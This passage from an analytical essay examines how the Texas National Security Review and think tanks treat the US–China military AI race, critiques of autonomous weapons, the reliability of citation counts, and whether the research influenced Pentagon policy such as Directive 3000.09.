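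In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Ben Vagle (2026) objects on factual grounds, contending that people who expect China to "win" if America slows its AI development misread what Beijing can do. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American experts wrongly believed that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles. That belief helped to justify an American sprint to build more (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

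The analogy with Soviet missiles is limited because the missiles were secret, whereas the best Chinese models are public and only some months behind American ones. But being close behind does not mean that China is about to win, and public models are little evidence of how well its armed forces use AI. Vagle's argument, unlike Suchman's, would fail if China proved stronger than he thinks.

### Whether the criticism applies to TNSR

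Roff's complaint barely applies to TNSR, because its authors have mostly avoided or rejected the phrase "arms race". Suchman's complaint does apply, because Horowitz, Scharre and *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) all treat military advantage over rivals as a legitimate aim. Horowitz's 2018 article examines how AI could change the ranking of military powers. *The Arsenal of Democracy*, which is about deterring China, starts from America's shrinking margin of deterrence and recommends more munitions, drones and submarines. Scharre wants the United States to compete "smartly".

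Scharre comes closest to questioning whether military competition makes a state safer. He draws on the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argued that arming is sometimes the best choice even if a rival responds, but that in other cases restraint or arms control would leave a state safer. Scharre does not address Suchman's broader question of whether global military dominance protects Americans at all.

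The obvious reply to her is that the rivalry exists whatever scholars call it. The United States and China would still prepare for a possible war over Taiwan if everyone stopped using the word "race", so TNSR has good reason to study how that war might go. But the rivalry's existence doesn't settle how fast either country should field AI or how much testing it should do. The choice of words seems to matter for these questions, since Hegseth derives his deadlines from the claim that speed decides the race.

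### Objections to the weapons themselves

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if no rivalry existed. TNSR has addressed these objections mainly as a matter of law. Nathan Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that some autonomous weapons can meet the legal duty to tell fighters from civilians.

Suchman argues that a machine cannot learn to recognize combatants. People can label thousands of pictures of cats and dogs to train a system because they agree on what those animals look like. They have no such agreement about who is a combatant, especially when insurgents wear no uniform and live among civilians, so more data would not make the labels reliable. She adds that a precise weapon can still be aimed at the wrong target.

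This argument is strong for counter-insurgency and weak for some other uses. Ships and bases already have automated defences that target incoming rockets and missiles rather than people. One can therefore defend some autonomous weapons and still accept much of what Suchman says. TNSR has also published evidence that supports her argument. In the 2020 roundtable, Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and society at Cornell, described drone operators who mistook armed men for attackers when the men were on their way to a wedding where guests customarily fire guns.

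Legality is only one of the objections to autonomous weapons. A weapon could pick out lawful targets perfectly and still contribute to a war that moves too fast for its commanders. Quaranto cites Human Rights Watch, which says autonomous weapons threaten human dignity and the right to a remedy as well as the right to life. By his count, more than 120 countries support a treaty to prohibit and regulate such weapons, while a few powerful ones, including the United States, oppose even discussing it. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules but did not settle whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat.

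### Think tanks and War on the Rocks

Think tanks disagree about the race, sometimes within one institution. In April, CNAS's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (2025) warned that a "techno-authoritarian future" was likely unless American policy changed. A July commentary from CNAS (2025) rejected comparisons with the atomic bomb project and the moon landing, because AI has no clear endpoint. Much like Horowitz, it argued that the lasting advantage will go to countries that put AI to widespread use, regardless of which country has the best model.

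The Lowy Institute in Australia has likewise published doubts about the race metaphor, which implies a finish line. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* offers some evidence for these doubts. Among users of one programming tool in 2025, the most popular model changed nearly every month. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were Chinese. These figures count commercial users, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to keep a lead than of military strength.

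War on the Rocks publishes both warnings about nuclear risk, such as Scharre and Depp's, and articles about keeping America's lead, such as Elbaum's *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026). Elbaum warns that adversaries need not break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can extract what they need from the public models on which those systems rely. They can do this through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Elbaum's title implies that the United States has an edge worth protecting, but if rivals can copy it this way, the first-mover advantage is small and there is less to gain from racing to be first.

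*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers that RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned on a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can match or surpass people across most valuable tasks. Horowitz was one of the editors. The contributors mostly take the competition as given and disagree about what makes it dangerous.

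Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. She argues that a faster and more open race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because companies and governments already cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competitors have good reasons to keep secrets.

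James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in a first strike. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. Karl Mueller points out that a state might attack a rival's AI projects merely because it believes the rival is close to such a capability. A state that exaggerates its AI could therefore provoke an attack as well as wasteful spending, which makes the bluff Cummings described riskier than she suggested.

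Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use the phrase "AI arms race", but argue that such a race could give rivals a reason to cooperate. Traditional arms control works badly for AI because military and civilian systems are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from markets. The cartel would have less control over open-weight models, which an army can adapt without the developer's help.

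## Citations and use by governments

The public citation figures for TNSR's articles on AI are too poor to rank the articles. Policy uptake, meaning that officials cited, used or acted on a piece of research, is harder to establish than citations, and most of the evidence for it concerns the authors rather than the journal.

### Citation counts

Three TNSR articles, by Horowitz (2018), Scharre (2021) and Lindsay (2023), are naturally compared with Goldfarb and Lindsay's 2022 article in *International Security*, but databases that compile citations automatically are a poor tool for comparing their citations.

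exaly's *Michael C Horowitz* (2024), a citation database's list of Horowitz's work as of 1 February 2024, shows 84 papers and 4,845 citations. The TNSR article is not among them. More than a third of the papers are about digestion and seem to belong to a medical researcher with the same name. The most-cited paper on the list, with 414 citations, is about gut hormones. The list does have counts for Horowitz's articles in other journals, such as 100 for a 2016 article on drones in *International Security* and 54 for a 2019 article on autonomous weapons in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*.

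The figures for Scharre are little better. Rankless' *Paul Scharre*, which uses data from the open database OpenAlex, showed about 1,500 citations in 2026. Only 80 of these were "indexed" citations, meaning they came from papers that have themselves been cited. The 80 are spread over five works. One is listed under the Texas Digital Library and is probably a TNSR article, though it may not be the 2021 essay. It is probably also one of the two works that have no title on the page, which have three and nine citations.

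Rankless's page on Jon R. Lindsay listed 628 indexed citations in October 2025 but gave no count for each article. The total also covers papers in ear, nose and throat journals.

These databases therefore do not reliably show which of the four articles scholars cite most. Google Scholar would probably show higher counts because it also includes theses and think-tank reports, but this also makes its totals a looser measure of academic influence.

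Citation counts would also need adjusting for each article's age. By December 2026, Horowitz's article was eight and a half years old, Scharre's five and a half, Goldfarb and Lindsay's almost five, and Lindsay's three. If all four were cited at the same rate, Horowitz's would have nearly three times as many citations as Lindsay's.

### The journal's indexing

Part of the problem is how TNSR's articles enter the databases, which often match references by DOI, a permanent code that identifies a document. Horowitz's CV (2024) gives DOIs for the articles listed around the 2018 article, but not for that one. Lindsay's CV, on Georgia Tech's website, likewise gives only a web link for the 2023 article. The University of Texas library keeps its own copy of *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. If it does the same for other articles, that may explain why Scharre's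 work appears under a library's name.

In November 2025, Klein and Maguire expected the main citation indices to add TNSR's articles "soon". Junior scholars rely on these indices for tenure and promotion. A year later, it is unclear whether the indices have added the articles.

This makes journal rankings misleading. Rankings usually depend on the impact factor, roughly the average number of recent citations per article, and a journal outside the main indices doesn't have an official one. *International Security* has about 53,200 citations from peer-reviewed work to some 1,700 articles, or roughly 31 each, according to exaly. TNSR's absence from a ranking is not evidence that scholars ignore it.

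Joining the indices may not help the older articles, because an index can start its coverage with recent issues. Even a good impact factor would measure the whole journal, in which AI is a small subject. But the indices affect who writes for TNSR. A junior scholar who needs tenure has a reason to send their best work to *International Security* first, while established authors such as Horowitz don't need to worry about indexing.

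### How other writers use the articles

*The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry*, from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS, relies on Horowitz's article for part of its argument, quoting him on adoption rather than citing him only for a familiar point such as the comparison between AI and electricity. It also opens much as his article does, with the same remark by Vladimir Putin and a nearly identical sentence about AI's "potentially deterministic influence" on world politics.

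The TNSR articles address subjects central to the field. In *تكنولوجيات الذكاء الاصطناعي وحقل العلاقات الدولية*, a review of research on AI in international relations, the political scientist Ingvild Bode names the balance of power as one of four main themes and work that looks "beyond the AI arms race" as one of three newer ones. Horowitz wrote about the first and Scharre about the second, but scholars studied the balance of power long before either article, so the overlap is weak evidence that TNSR set the agenda.

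### Citation by government bodies

A direct citation in a government document is the best evidence that governments use a journal's research. The clearest example for TNSR comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. The laboratory's Center for Global Security Research held a workshop on AI and nuclear deterrence in September 2018, four months after Horowitz's article came out. *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* (Loss 2018) lists the article as reading for the first panel. It also summarises the argument in a paragraph, including the two possible futures for first-mover advantage, so participants could learn the argument from the summary alone.

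The article was one of 20 readings Loss chose for the first three panels. Three were CNAS publications, two of which Horowitz had co-written, while TNSR, RAND and *International Security* had one each. A participant who learned Horowitz's ideas could easily have got them from the CNAS publications.

A reading list shows the organisers thought the article worth reading, but not that it changed anyone's decision. Stronger evidence would be a citation in a document written to advise legislators or set policy, such as a Congressional Research Service report, the notes to the National Security Commission on AI's report or a Pentagon directive. The best evidence would be an official recommendation that relied on the article.

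### Authors in office

Horowitz worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, first as director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and later as a deputy assistant secretary. During that time the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, had issued the original in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

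The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It sets rules for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons, and guidelines meant to make failures rarer and less harmful. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense. It added ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on weapons.

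Horowitz presented the revision to reporters as "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense, and said that it did not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically, but saw this as a failing and called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

TNSR had little opportunity to influence the directive, since most of the approach dates from 2012, five years before the journal existed. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original. CNAS's *Artificial intelligence arms race does not exist* (2021) lists his former post as special assistant to the under secretary of defense for policy, whose office is responsible for the directive. Scharre, at least, wrote his TNSR articles after working in government.

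The directive's practical effect is also hard to determine. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

The other relevant policy from Horowitz's time in office is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in February 2023. Its non-binding principles include testing military AI properly and using it lawfully. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

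Horowitz had a clearer intellectual connection to this policy. Before taking office he argued for confidence-building measures, steps that make rivals' behaviour easier to predict, and the declaration fits that description. But he made that case in *Orbis*, the *Washington Quarterly* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to exaly's list. TNSR has published a related article, Megan Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, which is listed on the journal's page for Scharre and examines how feasible it would be to control military uses of AI. Neither link is enough to credit the journal with the declaration.

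The declaration's current standing is uncertain. It is not binding, and the Trump administration has emphasized speed far more than shared rules. In February 2026, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* through the Council on Foreign Relations.

### One article in several outlets

Even if officials had plainly acted on Horowitz's ideas, it would be hard to give TNSR separate credit for them, because other organizations also publicized the article. Perry World House, where Horowitz was associate director, listed *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* on its website on 15 May 2018. CNAS posted the article's opening among its commentary on 30 May, with a link to TNSR for the rest. Horowitz and Evans (2018) discussed the argument in *Will Artificial Intelligence Change Everything?*, a podcast that War on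 the Rocks released on 25 June. CNAS listed the podcast under the same title two days later (CNAS 2018).

An official could have found the argument in any of these places that summer, and might have remembered it as a CNAS paper. The outlets were also not independent judges of the article's quality. The podcast's description calls it the most comprehensive on its subject, but Evans, the podcast's host, was also TNSR's publisher.

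The article is based on adoption capacity theory, which Horowitz set out before the journal existed, in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. TNSR gave him space to apply the theory to AI at length and put the article through anonymous review, and the other outlets helped it reach more readers.

Scharre's work has spread in the same way. CNAS listed *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* as its own commentary in June 2021, and in July Scharre discussed the subject on Government Matters, a programme about the federal government. CNAS had also listed an earlier TNSR essay as its own commentary (CNAS 2020). Horowitz has continued to write for other outlets. The War on the Rocks page *Michael Horowitz* lists articles from 2018 or earlier to May 2026, including one on how the US Navy could field large numbers of cheap weapons.

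### Advice on adoption and on testing

Think tank staff can also reach officials directly, by briefing them in private, testifying to Congress and holding workshops. They can publish while a decision is still open, too. For example, Scharre's commentary in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) came out on 4 March, less than two months after Hegseth issued his AI strategy.

It also appeared during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In January, Hegseth had ordered companies to let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the coercive action the Pentagon then took against the company as unprecedented.

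Scharre wrote that the Pentagon needs to adopt AI faster and that its strategy "rightly focuses on speed", but that AI assurance, the work of checking that systems do what they should, has to catch up. He presented this as a military need rather than an ethical concession. On this view, commanders may refuse to use weapons that have not been tested enough. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because its operators did not understand what the automation was doing. After the second incident the military in effect stopped using Patriot for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

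The advice on adoption matches what the government has done since. On 5 June President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. Two months after Hegseth proposed the command, Pentagon leaders issued guidance with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Horowitz thought this kind of reorganisation would decide who gains from AI.

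But this is only a resemblance, which is the weakest evidence that research influenced policy. The government had other reasons to act, including the use of drones in Ukraine, competition with China and lobbying by companies that sell AI. Complaints about slow military bureaucracy are also much older than TNSR. To show influence, someone would need to find an official who changed course because of the research, or a feature of the policy that is hard to explain without it.

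There is less sign that the government took the advice on testing. In a June memorandum, Trump told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Trump thus treated a policy as a possible barrier, although Scharre had argued in March that it was a fallacy to blame policies for slow adoption. Scharre thought the real obstacles were bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change.

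In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The revised text did not yet exist, and a yearly review could also improve safety because the technology changes quickly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July while the update was pending, argued for tighter definitions, noting that some weapons fielded as semi-autonomous can already operate fully autonomously. The update was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The update's testing rules will be better evidence than the memorandum of whether the Pentagon has rejected this half of Scharre's advice.

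Officials may welcome advice to move faster more than advice to accept a delay. Scharre told TIME that his worry about accidents with military AI is a minority view among national security specialists, because they tend to put staying ahead of competitors first. If so, advice to move faster will look influential whoever gives it. Persuading officials to accept a delay would be better evidence of a journal's or think tank's influence.
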